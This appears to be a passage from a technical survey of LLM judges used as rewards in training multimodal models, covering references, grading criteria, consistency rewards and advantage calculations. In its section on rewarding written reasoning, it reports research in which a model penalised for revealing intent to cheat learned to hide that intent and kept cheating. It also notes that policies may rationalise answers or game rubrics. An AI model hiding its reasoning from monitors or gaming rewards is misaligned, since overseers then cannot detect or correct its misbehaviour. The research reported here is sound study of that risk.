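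That judge receives the question, the reference and the policy's answer, but no frames. Its prompt asks whether the two answers show an equivalent understanding of the video, and includes these instructions:

- Accept different wording, style and organisation if the meaning is the same.
- Be lenient with minor details and strict with major factual errors.
- Consider whether a human evaluator would call both answers correct.

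The judge returns 1 if the answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not.

The second instruction leaves the judge to decide which details are minor. The colour of a laptop is minor in a summary of a film, but it is the whole answer to a question about the laptop's colour. The judge can usually distinguish these cases when the prompt includes the question. Leniency is riskier for details that the reference leaves out, because a judge that can't check an invented detail may dismiss it as minor.

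A wrong verdict also has a larger effect than the 1-or-0 scale suggests. Ge and colleagues add a reward for using the frame tools,

R_tool = s × (0.2 + 0.8 × R_acc)

where R_acc is the verdict on the final answer and s is 1.2 if the policy used both tools. This reward is 0.24 after a verdict of 0 and 1.2 after a verdict of 1. Together with the verdict itself, a single misjudgement can shift the total reward by 1.96.

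Showing the judge the video would require choosing which frames to show. In this system, responses to the same question start from different samples of 32 to 64 frames at different resolutions, and the policy then requests further frames. A judge with its own fixed sample might miss the two seconds in which the laptop appears and reject a correct answer. Giving the judge the frames the policy requested would prevent this, but the judge could not then notice an event the policy never looked for.

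The trained model scored 60.9% on Video-MME, a benchmark with videos up to an hour long, while the original model scored 53.6%. All the questions in the main evaluation, including those in Video-MME, are multiple-choice, so the results are only indirect evidence about the free-form judge.

### Judges that see the image

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a policy that handles text, images, audio and video. Rules provide the reward for verifiable tasks such as mathematics and coding. For other tasks, the judge is one of two existing Alibaba models. Qwen3, which reads only text, judges general tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL, which can read images, judges visually grounded ones. The judge also receives a ground-truth or reference answer "where applicable", so some tasks apparently have none.

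This arrangement gives each text or image task a judge with suitable abilities. Neither model can process sound, so each has to rely on text about a recording when it grades a response about one, much as Yang and colleagues' judge relies on text about a picture.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language model from the same company, trained with a judge that scores each response against a ground-truth reference. That stage of training includes captioning, reading text in images and telling the time from pictures of clocks. The judge is either Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which accepts images, or Qwen3, which accepts only text. When Qwen3 grades a caption that mentions a cat and the reference doesn't, it can't check whether the cat is in the image or was invented.

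*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a multimodal generative reward model that the company YuanLab.ai trained specifically to judge multimodal tasks. It assesses captions, chart analysis, text recognition, code reasoning and screenshots. It grades semantic accuracy, logical correctness and clarity of description, and checks whether the text fits the image.

Its training data combined internal examples with six public preference datasets: RLAIF-V, RLHF-V, POVID, MM-RLHF, VL-Feedback and WildVision-Battle. Some record human judgements, such as the corrections in RLHF-V, while others, such as VL-Feedback, contain feedback from AI models. A multimodal teacher model wrote scored examples in a fixed format, and the judge first learned to imitate them. The developers then used rejection sampling, in which the judge produced new gradings and only those that passed a filter went into further training.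 They also applied a debiasing step to examples the judge had got wrong.

The account of this judge doesn't mention a reference answer at grading time, but references played a part in training its text-only counterpart. For each prompt, the developers mixed an existing answer from their fine-tuning data with seven new responses, and a teacher model scored them all from 1 to 10. They kept the example only if the existing answer alone had the highest score. This removes many cases in which the teacher was wrong, but also those in which a new response was as good or better. The judge could therefore learn to prefer the style of the fine-tuning data.

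A judge that grades from the image without a reference has to read the image accurately. If it reads a bar on a chart as 42 when the true value is 47, it will mark a correct response wrong, and without a reference that gives the 47, nothing in the prompt will correct the error. However, because it sees the image, this judge may notice when a response describes something that isn't there, such as a cat on the sofa.

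For some tasks, the judge needs to see video. No text written in advance can show whether a robot's particular attempt to put a bowl on a plate succeeded. In *VLAW* (2026), a small vision-language model judges each attempt from 16 video frames. When asked directly, it answered yes too often, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 attempts that people had labelled, this threshold substantially reduced the number of failures that the judge accepted.

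*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes another way to make such a judge more cautious. The judge grades each video five times, and the attempt earns a reward only if at least four verdicts are positive. A short, general prompt worked better than longer ones with robot-specific criteria, which made the judge too strict.

### Choosing between the designs

The systems differ in both the image and the reference, so a developer has two decisions to make.

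| System | Judge | Image or video | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A separate language model | No | Yes |
| Ge and colleagues, free-form answers | GPT-4o mini | No | Yes |
| *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* | Qwen3 or Qwen2.5-VL, depending on the task | Apparently, for visual tasks | Where applicable |
| *Yuan3.0 Flash* | A multimodal model trained for grading | Yes | None mentioned |
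| *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* | Qwen3-VL | Yes | No |

None of these works directly compares the same judge with and without the image on the same responses, so the choice has to rest partly on reasoning. The most useful consideration is how much of the visible content in a typical response the reference covers. Let c be the share of a response's visual claims that the reference can settle. Suppose that adding the image raises the judge's accuracy by g on the remaining claims, and lowers it by h on the covered ones, because the judge sometimes trusts its own misreading over the reference. Adding the image then improves accuracy overall if

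(1 − c) × g > c × h

If, for illustration, g is 30 percentage points and h is 3, the image helps whenever the reference covers less than about 91% of the visual claims. A developer can estimate g and h by having people label a few hundred claims and running the judge on them with and without the image. If accepting invented details does more harm than rejecting correct ones, the two kinds of error need different weights.

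For a question about a number on a chart or the colour of a laptop, c is close to 1, and a text-only judge is better and uses less compute. For captions and long descriptions, c is usually much lower, and the judge should see the image. It should normally see the reference too, which helps prevent it from misjudging the main claims when it misreads the image. When no reference can exist, as with the robot, the judge has to see the video.

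Developers can also raise c by writing fuller references. A detailed description of each photograph would let a text-only judge confirm the afternoon light, and a person or model would have to examine the photograph only once, however many responses the policy produced. The description would need careful checking, and it would have to be very thorough before the fact that it didn't mention a cat became good evidence that there was none.

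Coverage can also change during training. If the policy starts to write longer answers, more of its claims will fall outside the reference, and a text-only judge that worked well at first will be able to check a smaller share of each response.

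## Grading for agreement with the reference, consistent reasoning and relevant attributes

A judge that has the question, the reference answer and perhaps the image still needs criteria for grading the response. Developers of multimodal models use three in particular, each of which catches mistakes that the other two miss. The response should agree with the reference, its reasoning should support its answer, and the properties it mentions should be relevant to the question.

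### What each criterion measures

A response agrees with the reference answer to the degree that it makes the same essential claims. In a prompt from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 "based on how well it compares to the reference response". The judge should consider factors including accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness, so a low rating could mean that the response was wrong or just hard to follow. *E-VAds* (2026), which covers questions about short e-commerce videos, scores the answer and the reasoning separately. Its judge compares the answer with an expert's and gives it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a response that makes only some of the essential claims gets partial credit.

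Reasoning is consistent when it holds together and supports the final answer. The judge in *Genesis* (2026) checks for contradictions between neighbouring steps and for circular arguments. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) covers answers that don't follow from the reasoning, such as a response that derives X = −11 but gives 10 as its final answer. Its judge identifies the conclusion the reasoning supports, extracts the final answer, and compares the two, ignoring trivial differences such as a missing unit. This check doesn't require a reference answer.

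Attribute relevance is whether the properties a response mentions, such as colour, position or expression, bear on the question. It is separate from truth, since a response can mention a real object that has nothing to do with the question. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses a similar criterion in a general-purpose reward prompt. The judge checks whether the response addresses the actual query, "avoids unnecessary tangents" and has a suitable scope, but gives a single overall score from 0 to 10 instead of scoring relevance separately.

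The reference answer to the question about the colour of the woman's laptop is "bright pink". Each response below fails one criterion and passes the other two.

| Criterion failed | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | The laptop on her knees is silver. | Silver |
| Reasoning consistency | The laptop on her knees is silver. | Bright pink |
| Attribute relevance | The laptop on her knees is bright pink. | Bright pink, and the curtains behind her are striped |

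### A prompt that combines them

*SemReward-VL* (2026) comes close to using all three criteria. It describes a model that watches videos of developmental assessments and writes descriptions, from which a reader should be able to tell whether the person passed a given test item. The judge, Qwen3-8B, reads only text and makes separate yes-or-no checks:

- The description contains enough evidence, and the decision it implies agrees with the clinician's.
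- The text addresses the test item in question.
- The text is not garbled and does not contradict itself.

Another check covers videos paired with the wrong test item, for which the model should decline to decide. The reward is the sum of the checks that apply. When the researchers rewarded only agreement with the clinician, the model produced irrelevant or malformed text. Most recorded outcomes were passes, which made the problem worse because a description that merely hinted at a pass would usually have agreed with the clinician.

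The illustrative instructions below adapt this approach to questions about images. They combine elements of the prompts above, but none of these researchers used them in this form.

1. Compare the response's verdict with the reference's. If they differ, score agreement 0. Otherwise, score the share of the reference's supporting facts that the response includes.
2. Work out which conclusion the reasoning supports. Score consistency 1 if it matches the final answer and no steps conflict, and 0 otherwise.
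3. List the properties that the response mentions. Score relevance 1 if all of them help to answer the question, and 0 otherwise.
4. Give a short reason before each score, and report the three scores separately.

A developer could also use a separate prompt for each criterion, as *SAIL-RL* (2025) does for the logic, factual accuracy and structure of a model's reasoning. This takes more computation but keeps the judge's score on one criterion from influencing its score on another.

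### A worked example

Imagine a photograph of a kitchen and the question "Is this safe for a toddler?" The reference answer is "No. A pan handle overhangs the edge of the stove, and a knife lies on a low table." The total reward is

0.6 × agreement + 0.2 × consistency + 0.2 × relevance

and the policy produces four responses.

| Response | Agreement | Consistency | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
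| A: Not safe. The pan handle sticks out over the stove's edge, and there is a knife on the low table. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B: Not safe. There is a knife on the low table. | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C: Not safe, because of the pan handle and the knife on the low table. The floor tiles measure 30 by 30 cm. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D: The pan handle sticks out and a knife is within reach on the low table, so the kitchen is safe. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

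The tile measurements in Response C are made up. A judge without the photograph can't detect this, but it can still mark them down because the size of the tiles would be irrelevant even if it were correct. If the made-up detail had been a lit burner, it would have been relevant, and a text-only judge would have given the response full marks.

D names both hazards but then draws the wrong conclusion. It loses 0.8 for this one mistake because its verdict is wrong and contradicts its own reasoning, so it gets no credit for agreement or consistency. A developer who thinks a parent would still benefit from hearing about the hazards could give partial credit for naming them.

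Agreement with the reference has more weight than the other two criteria combined, so a response that agrees fully scores at least 0.6, and one with the wrong verdict scores at most 0.4. *Genesis* also gives the correct answer more weight than the quality of the reasoning. The average score in this group is 0.675, so D is the only response that training would make less likely.

However, adding up the scores can favor a response that mentions neither hazard. A fifth response, "There are no hazards here, so it is safe", would get 0 for agreement but 1 for consistency and 1 for relevance. Its total would be 0.4, twice D's.

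*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether to reward a model for being consistently wrong. In its method, ACRE, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again from the same reasoning after the options change order. Giving the right answer both times earned a bonus of 1. The researchers varied the bonus for giving the same wrong answer both times and measured accuracy on MMVU, a set of questions about videos. Accuracy was 64.3% with no such bonus, 65.6% with a bonus of 0.3 and 62.9% with 0.5. The smaller bonus may have helped, but the differences are small and come from one benchmark.

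### Why correct answers are not enough

Rewarding only the final answer can make reasoning less consistent with the answer. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual questions with a reward only for correct final answers. Between training steps 60 and 140, the share of responses whose reasoning did not match their answer rose from 6% to 19%. Over the whole run, accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but almost all of the net gain came from correct answers that the reasoning did not support. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%.

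When a language model judge also scored the quality of the reasoning, the share of answers that were both correct and consistent reached 52.3%. It reached 54.7% when the judge ranked the correct responses to each question against one another. In both cases, accuracy was slightly higher than with the answer-only reward.

A judge also made these measurements, and manual checks found two recurring errors. In some multiple-choice questions, the options appear only in the image. A text-only judge may then report a mismatch between reasoning about a red car and the final answer "B", because the text doesn't show that B is the red car. The judge also tended to miss cases where a response first suggests one answer and later gives another with little explanation.

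Inconsistency between reasoning and answer can also lower the policy's reward. On MMVU, Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of the responses from another model, Video-R1-7B, had sound reasoning but a wrong answer, like response D, while only 2.5% had flawed reasoning but a correct answer. An answer-only reward discourages the sound reasoning in the first group and reinforces the flawed reasoning in the second.

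### Comparing the reasoning with a trusted example

One way to grade reasoning is to give the judge reference reasoning as well as, or instead of, a reference answer. *iVGR* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to help models find small details in large photographs. The policy writes two kinds of response to each question, one that gives the coordinates of a box around each object it refers to and one that reasons in ordinary words. A response with boxes can become the reference if it has a valid format, reaches the correct answer, and places its boxes accurately enough.

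The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, can't see the photograph. Its prompt tells it to assume that the reference describes the image correctly and to compare the descriptions in the other response's reasoning with it:

| Score | Description of the image |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Contradicts the reference |
| 0.3 | No contradiction, but both omits details and adds new ones |
| 0.7 | No contradiction, but either omits details or adds new ones |
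| 1.0 | No contradiction, omission or addition |

The researchers call this a consistency reward, but it measures how well a response's reasoning agrees with the reference reasoning. The judge doesn't see the final answer, so a response could describe everything correctly, choose the wrong option and still score 1.0. A separate reward for accuracy has to catch that error. The rubric also lowers the score when a response adds true details that aren't in the reference. If a response mentioned an open cupboard full of bleach in the kitchen that the reference reasoning left out, it could score at most 0.7.

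On its own, the consistency reward only raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 71.0% to 71.5%, and accuracy on one of them fell from 87.4% to 86.4%. The average rose to 72.4% when the system also kept the best reference reasoning found so far for each question, so that a good example remained available later in training. The quality of the judge mattered about as much. The full system averaged 71.5% with a 14-billion-parameter judge and 72.4% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Adding the consistency reward lengthened the training of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 35 hours to 39 and required four additional processors to run the judge.

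### Grading each link in the chain

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, grade consistency more directly. They trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply from the transcript and video of a session. Before it replies, the model writes down how it understands the client's state and what it plans to do, such as reflecting the client's mixed feelings back to them. The judge, a vision-language model, then grades two links:

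- Plan coherence: the session supports the model's understanding of the client, and the plan follows from that understanding.
- Plan execution: the reply carries out the plan.

The judge gives each link one of four grades: full (1.0), substantial (0.6), weak (0.3) or none (0.0). "Substantial" requires the core of the link to be intact, and the judge must choose the lower grade in borderline cases. It is also told not to consider whether it would have chosen a different approach.

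The weaker of the two links sets the consistency score, which then discounts a separate reward for the quality of the reply:

r_consistency = min(r_plan, r_execution)

r_final = r_outcome × [α + (1 − α) × r_consistency]

Here r_outcome is the quality reward, and α, which was 0.5, is the share of it that a completely inconsistent response keeps. Suppose a response has a quality reward of 0.8, a fully coherent plan and weak execution. The consistency score is 0.3, the discount factor is 0.65, and the final reward is 0.52. Averaging the links would have given a final reward of 0.66, because the good plan would have partly offset the failure to follow it.

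Multiplying also removes the odd result from the kitchen example. If the agreement reward is 0, the final reward is 0 no matter how consistent the response is, so a response claiming there are no hazards would get no reward.

The quality reward uses the real counsellor's reply as a reference, and 70% of that reward measures similarity to it in wording and meaning. The judge doesn't receive this reference, so it can recognise that a reply follows a sensible plan even when the real counsellor took a different approach. The quality reward may still penalise such a reply.

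Adding the consistency reward to the same training reduced the share of inconsistent responses from 43.28% to 11.82%. Most of the improvement was in following the plan. The share of responses with at least substantial execution rose from 59.92% to 89.00%, while the figure for plan coherence rose from 84.80% to 95.75%. GPT-5.5 judged the responses on the same two criteria used to train the policy, so these results could partly reflect the policy learning to suit the rubric.

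A human evaluation gives more independent support. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students compared 300 pairs of outputs and preferred the new model for consistency in 75.7% of comparisons and the other model in 11.7%. For helpfulness, they preferred the new model by 67.2% to 10.3%. The experiments don't compare the weaker link with an average, or a discount with an added bonus, so they support the reward as a whole but not these particular choices.

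### Measuring consistency without a judge

If some reasoning supports an answer, a model that reads the reasoning should consider that answer likely. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, turn this idea into a reward that requires no judge. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about what someone in a video should do next. The reward works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses, and only those at least as accurate as the group's average stay in consideration.
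2. A slowly updated copy of the policy reads the question, the video and each response's reasoning. It then calculates how likely the response's answer is.
3. A cap of 0.95 applies to this likelihood, so that the policy gains nothing from pushing it still higher.
4. A correct response earns a bonus of 0.5 if its likelihood is no more than 0.01 below the average of the responses still in consideration.

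The likelihood in the second step is

p = (1/|a|) × Σ π_c(aᵢ | x, t, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where x is the question and video, t is the reasoning, a is an answer of |a| tokens, and π_c is the probability that the copy gives to each token. An answer that is easy to guess from the video will have a high p whatever the reasoning. Comparing responses to the same question largely removes this effect, because it raises p for all of them.

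The researchers also dropped the KL penalty, a common term in the training objective that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The table shows the effect of each change separately. GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer. The accuracy figures are for the hardest of three test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewarding correct answers | 46.7% | 57.9% |
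| Without the KL penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Without the penalty, with a bonus proportional to p | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Without the penalty, with a bonus if the copy answers correctly from the reasoning | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 53.4% | 82.4% |

Dropping the penalty accounted for nearly half of the full method's 24.5-point gain in consistency and more than two-thirds of its gain in accuracy. The bonus added 12.4 points of consistency and 2.1 points of accuracy. The most consistent policy in the table was not the most accurate, so a developer who optimises consistency alone may end up with a less accurate policy.

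ACRE's shuffled options provide a similar test. After the options changed order, the model gave the same answer to 49.8% of MMVU questions with ordinary training and 74.6% with ACRE. Shuffling catches reasoning that ends with "so the answer is C" and offers no way to recognise the answer under another letter. The likelihood test is weaker at catching this, because a sentence like that makes C almost certain even if nothing before it supports C.

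Both tests suit questions with short, known answers. Response A in the kitchen example could have been written in hundreds of equally good ways, so the probability of its exact wording is weak evidence of whether the reasoning supports it. Open-ended answers therefore still need a judge that can compare meanings.

### Asking about attributes one at a time

A single overall score can fail to reflect a difference in the attribute that matters. *AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training a model to generate images. The request was "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", and only one of two images showed this arrangement. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gave both images an overall score of 0.848 out of 1. When the researchers asked it whether the tree partially hid the bench, the probability of "yes" was 0.592 for the wrong image and 0.914 for the right one.

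Specific questions probably discriminate better because an overall score has to cover everything at once. If both images contain a convincing tree and bench but one arranges them wrongly, that error is one fault among many merits, and a judge that chooses from a few round numbers can easily give both images the same score. A question about the arrangement makes the judge consider only that difference.

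The example also depends on using the probability, since 0.592 is above one half and a plain yes-or-no verdict would probably have accepted both images. The probability is lower for the wrong image, and in training even a modest difference between two responses can determine which becomes more likely.

On the strength of this example, the researchers had a language model break each request into specific questions before training. Some covered content and others covered visual quality. The model had to turn vague properties into visible ones, so a request for hot coffee might lead to a question about steam rising from the cup. For each question, the score is

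v = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

and the reward is the square root of the average content score times the average quality score. An attractive image of the wrong thing therefore can't earn a high reward.

The researchers trained the image generator Bagel with three versions of the reward. The table shows Bagel's results on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects and properties, and on the long and short prompts of TIIF-Bench.

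| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, long | TIIF-Bench, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.0 | 78.6 | 75.2 |
| One overall score | 81.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| Specific questions, yes or no | 84.0 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| Specific questions, probabilities | 85.1 | 79.5 | 78.9 |

For short prompts, the type of reward made no real difference. On the other two tests, training on an overall score made Bagel worse. Training on specific questions prevented this decline, and using probabilities helped a little more. The benefit was larger for another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose GenEval score rose from 79.8 to 82.9 with an overall score and to 86.0 with specific questions.

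These questions come from the request and check whether an image has the attributes it should. To grade a written response for relevance, a judge must also check for attributes that should not be there. For the kitchen, suitable questions would be whether the response mentions the pan handle, whether it mentions the knife, and whether everything else it mentions affects a toddler's safety.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a way to generate such questions from a reference. A model receives the image, the question and the reference answer, and writes a checklist for that question. If the reference is trustworthy, the model must also confirm that the reference passes every essential item. This check would remove an item requiring the colour of the stove, for example, so that a correct response wouldn't lose reward for leaving it out. The checklist can still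 omit something important, such as the bleach in the cupboard.

### Whether to reward written reasoning

Rewarding a policy's reasoning changes what it writes, and may make that text a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model in training when its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. They therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning, which developers can otherwise read to detect such behaviour.

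A consistency reward doesn't penalise any particular topic, but its effect can also be cosmetic. A policy can remove a contradiction by changing its answer to follow from its reasoning, or by changing its reasoning to justify the answer it would have given anyway. A judge that compares the reasoning with the answer gives both changes the same score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that the plan their model writes causes its reply. GRPO-CARE's accuracy gains suggest that better reasoning sometimes led to better answers, though they don't rule out some rationalisation.

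Developers can avoid this pressure by grading only the final answer, as Yang and colleagues' text-only judge did. *FACES* (2026), which concerns emotional-support conversations, does the same in some of its evaluations by removing the reasoning before passing the response to the judge. During training, however, its judge scores how well the model understands the situation and chooses a strategy.

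A judge that sees only the final answer cannot distinguish a well-supported answer from a lucky one. It would give full marks to the response that calls the laptop silver in its reasoning and "bright pink" in its answer. In the counselling experiment, when the model was trained without the consistency reward, 40.08% of its high-quality replies did not rest on a sound plan that it had written and followed. A judge that saw only the replies would have had no basis for marking them down. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will rely on the reasoning, as a doctor might when checking a model's reading of a scan.

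Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't keep it consistent with the answer either. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended only on final answers, and the reasoning still became three times as likely to conflict with them. Developers who use the reasoning to monitor a model still have reason to accept some inconsistency in exchange for not training on it, because a reader can see a contradiction but not cheating that the model doesn't mention.

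A possible compromise is to have the policy include a short explanation in its final answer and to grade only that. Response D would still lose credit, because its contradiction is in the text the parent reads. The private reasoning would earn no direct reward or penalty. But the same model writes both texts, so habits it learns in one could spread to the other, and none of these experiments tested for this.

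## Turning the judge's verdict into a reward

A judge's output may be a word, a score or a choice between two responses, but the training update needs one number for each response. Developers convert verdicts into numbers in several ways, and training on the same verdicts can affect a policy quite differently depending on the conversion.

### From rewards to advantages

Many of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares responses to the same question with one another. Once the judge has graded the group, each response gets an advantage:

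A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a response receives the same advantage.

Combining agreement, consistency and relevance gave the four kitchen responses scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.675 and their standard deviation is 0.295, so response A has an advantage of (1.0 − 0.675) / 0.295 = 1.10. The table gives the advantages for these scores and for three variations.

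| Response | Original scores | Pass or fail | Scores of A and C swapped | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: names both hazards | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| B: names one hazard | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0 |
| C: names both and adds made-up tile measurements | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.10 | 0 |
| D: calls the kitchen safe | −1.61 | −1.73 | −1.61 | 0 |

If the judge grades only the verdict on safety, pass or fail, then A, B and C all pass. The policy learns to avoid D's mistake, but A and C have the same advantage, so the update reinforces the tile measurements as much as the clean answer.

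If the judge swaps the scores of A and C, the padded answer gets the largest upward push. The mean and standard deviation stay the same, so a developer who monitors only these would not notice the swap. A smaller mistake can also change the advantage of a response that the judge graded correctly. If the judge overlooks the padding and gives C a score of 1.0, the group's mean rises, and B's advantage falls from 0.08 to −0.08.

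When all four responses get the same score, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. Su and colleagues then set the normalized reward to 0, because they consider the question too hard or too easy for the current policy. The system has generated and graded four responses without learning anything from the judge. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to make use of groups in which every response fails. The policy rewrites its failed responses using the judge's criticisms, and a successful rewrite replaces one of the failures in the group.

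Scores that are almost equal can do more harm than equal ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArenaRL* that a policy's responses become more alike as it improves, so a judge may score all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose four equally good responses get 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 because the judge's scores vary slightly at random. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the top response gets a bigger upward push than A did in the kitchen example, even though it scored only 0.01 above the average. When the researchers had a judge grade one such group repeatedly, the random variation was about as large as the differences between the responses.

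One remedy is to leave out the division, as Huang and colleagues do. The advantage is then r − mean, and the four near-equal responses get −0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01. But the scale of the reward now affects the size of the update. A score from 1 to 10 causes updates nine times as large as the same score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the division, multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the advantages unchanged.

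### Pass or fail, and scores out of ten

A pass or a fail simply becomes 1 or 0. A score s from 1 to 10 becomes a reward between 0 and 1 with the formula

r = (s − 1) / 9

A finer scale can separate A from C, but only if the judge uses the extra grades reliably. For Step 3.5 Flash, a judge marked research reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or not satisfying each criterion in a rubric. The middle grade often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the developers merged the three grades into two, and training converged faster. MiniMax (2025) used a five-grade scale to train its model MiniMax-M1 on science and other factual questions, where the judge graded how well each response matched a known answer.

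A system also needs a rule for gradings that contain no readable score. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses the raw score from 1 to 10 as the reward and counts a missing score as 5. This default is often not neutral. If three responses score 8, 8 and 7 and the fourth score is unreadable, the fourth response has an advantage of −1.63, however good it is. In a group of poor responses, the same default would give it a positive advantage. Repeating the grading, or leaving the response out of the update, would avoid both errors.

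### The probability of "correct"

A developer can also use the judge's probability for its verdict, which may distinguish two responses that would both pass. Su and colleagues call this a soft reward and define it as

r = π(1) / [π(0) + π(1)]

where π(1) and π(0) are the probabilities that the judge gives to "correct" and "incorrect". If these are 0.72 and 0.18, with the rest on other tokens, the reward is 0.8. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response, so it can't check the reasoning. Its prompt tells it to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

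The formula replaced an earlier one that could give a higher reward for an "incorrect" verdict than for a "correct" one. In the earlier version, Su and colleagues sampled a verdict, then used π(1) as the reward if it was "correct" and 1 − π(0) if it was "incorrect". With the same probabilities, a "correct" verdict would have earned 0.72 and an "incorrect" verdict 0.82.

Their main dataset, ExamQA, contains 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics, psychology and civil engineering. They removed the multiple-choice options and translated the questions from Chinese into English. The experts' reference answers average about four words. For example, the answer to one psychology question is "Self-awareness guidance".

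Su and colleagues tested whether models could judge such answers by comparing model verdicts with human ones on 500 responses. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.83 for both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Qwen's agreement was lowest in the applied sciences, at 0.73. On a subset of 100 responses, a majority vote over up to ten Qwen verdicts did no better than a single verdict. These results support using models to judge short answers against an expert reference, but they provide little evidence about judging a paragraph of advice.

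Running the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on every response takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a smaller judge to imitate it. They first trained a policy on 40,000 questions, sampling four responses to each, while the large model marked every response correct or incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these 160,000 verdicts. Because the responses came from a policy in training, they had the uneven quality and messy formatting that the small judge would later encounter.

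For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 other questions with each type of reward and tested it on 6,000 more. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with GRPO, basic REINFORCE, and RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, pass or fail | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
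| 72B judge, pass or fail | 26.6% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| 72B judge, probability | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Trained 7B judge, pass or fail | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Trained 7B judge, probability | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

The policy scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after training only to imitate the reference answers. With every algorithm, both judges led to higher scores than the rule did. Using the judge's probability as the reward, instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, raised scores by 1.5 to 5.3 points. The small judge did about as well as the large one. The large model also graded this test, so the comparison with the rule may again favour the judges.

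The benefit of probabilities did not extend to school mathematics. The judges beat the rule there by 3.1 to 5.9 points, but the probability did slightly worse than pass or fail in five of six comparisons. This is probably because most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. In a sample of 3,000 soft rewards from mathematics training, 74% were below 0.1 and 17% were at least 0.9.

A graded reward is also useful only if the grades track correctness. In an earlier version of the experiments, Su and colleagues tried using the share of words the response had in common with the reference as the reward. Accuracy on school mathematics was 41.7%, compared with 57.2% for a pass-or-fail rule.

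The small judge needed its special training. With the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy's accuracy on the exam questions fell during training to 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO. Su and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence, because small models may give a correct response a low probability even when their verdict would be right. With GRPO and the same judge, accuracy ended at 27.1%. Dividing by the standard deviation may have helped by enlarging small differences between low probabilities, but the GRPO runs also used more responses per question.

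The small trained judge transferred well to other questions but less well to another policy. On two datasets with longer references, written by web users or language models, it beat the rule by 7.6 to 16.2 points. But when the policy was DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy on school mathematics was 49.3% with the rule, 40.6% with the small judge's probability and 23.1% with its pass-or-fail verdict. The 72B judge roughly matched the rule. The small judge was trained on responses from a Qwen policy, so it may have graded another model's responses less accurately. Its results don't support the researchers' description of the trends as consistent across both policies.

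Verdict probabilities are less informative when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge gives it. Wang and colleagues trained a judge of this kind to score single responses and found that 88.3% of its verdict probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Su and colleagues' judge gives its verdict immediately, so its probabilities can reflect more uncertainty.

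### Comparing the response with a reference

Another approach is to ask whether the response is better than a reference answer. According to *EvoRS* (2026), the result can be expressed as a label for the winner, a probability of winning or, over several comparisons, a win rate.

For tasks without a known answer, such as creative writing, MiniMax used three rewards:

- −1 if the response is worse than the reference
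- 0 if the two are similar
- 1 if the response is better

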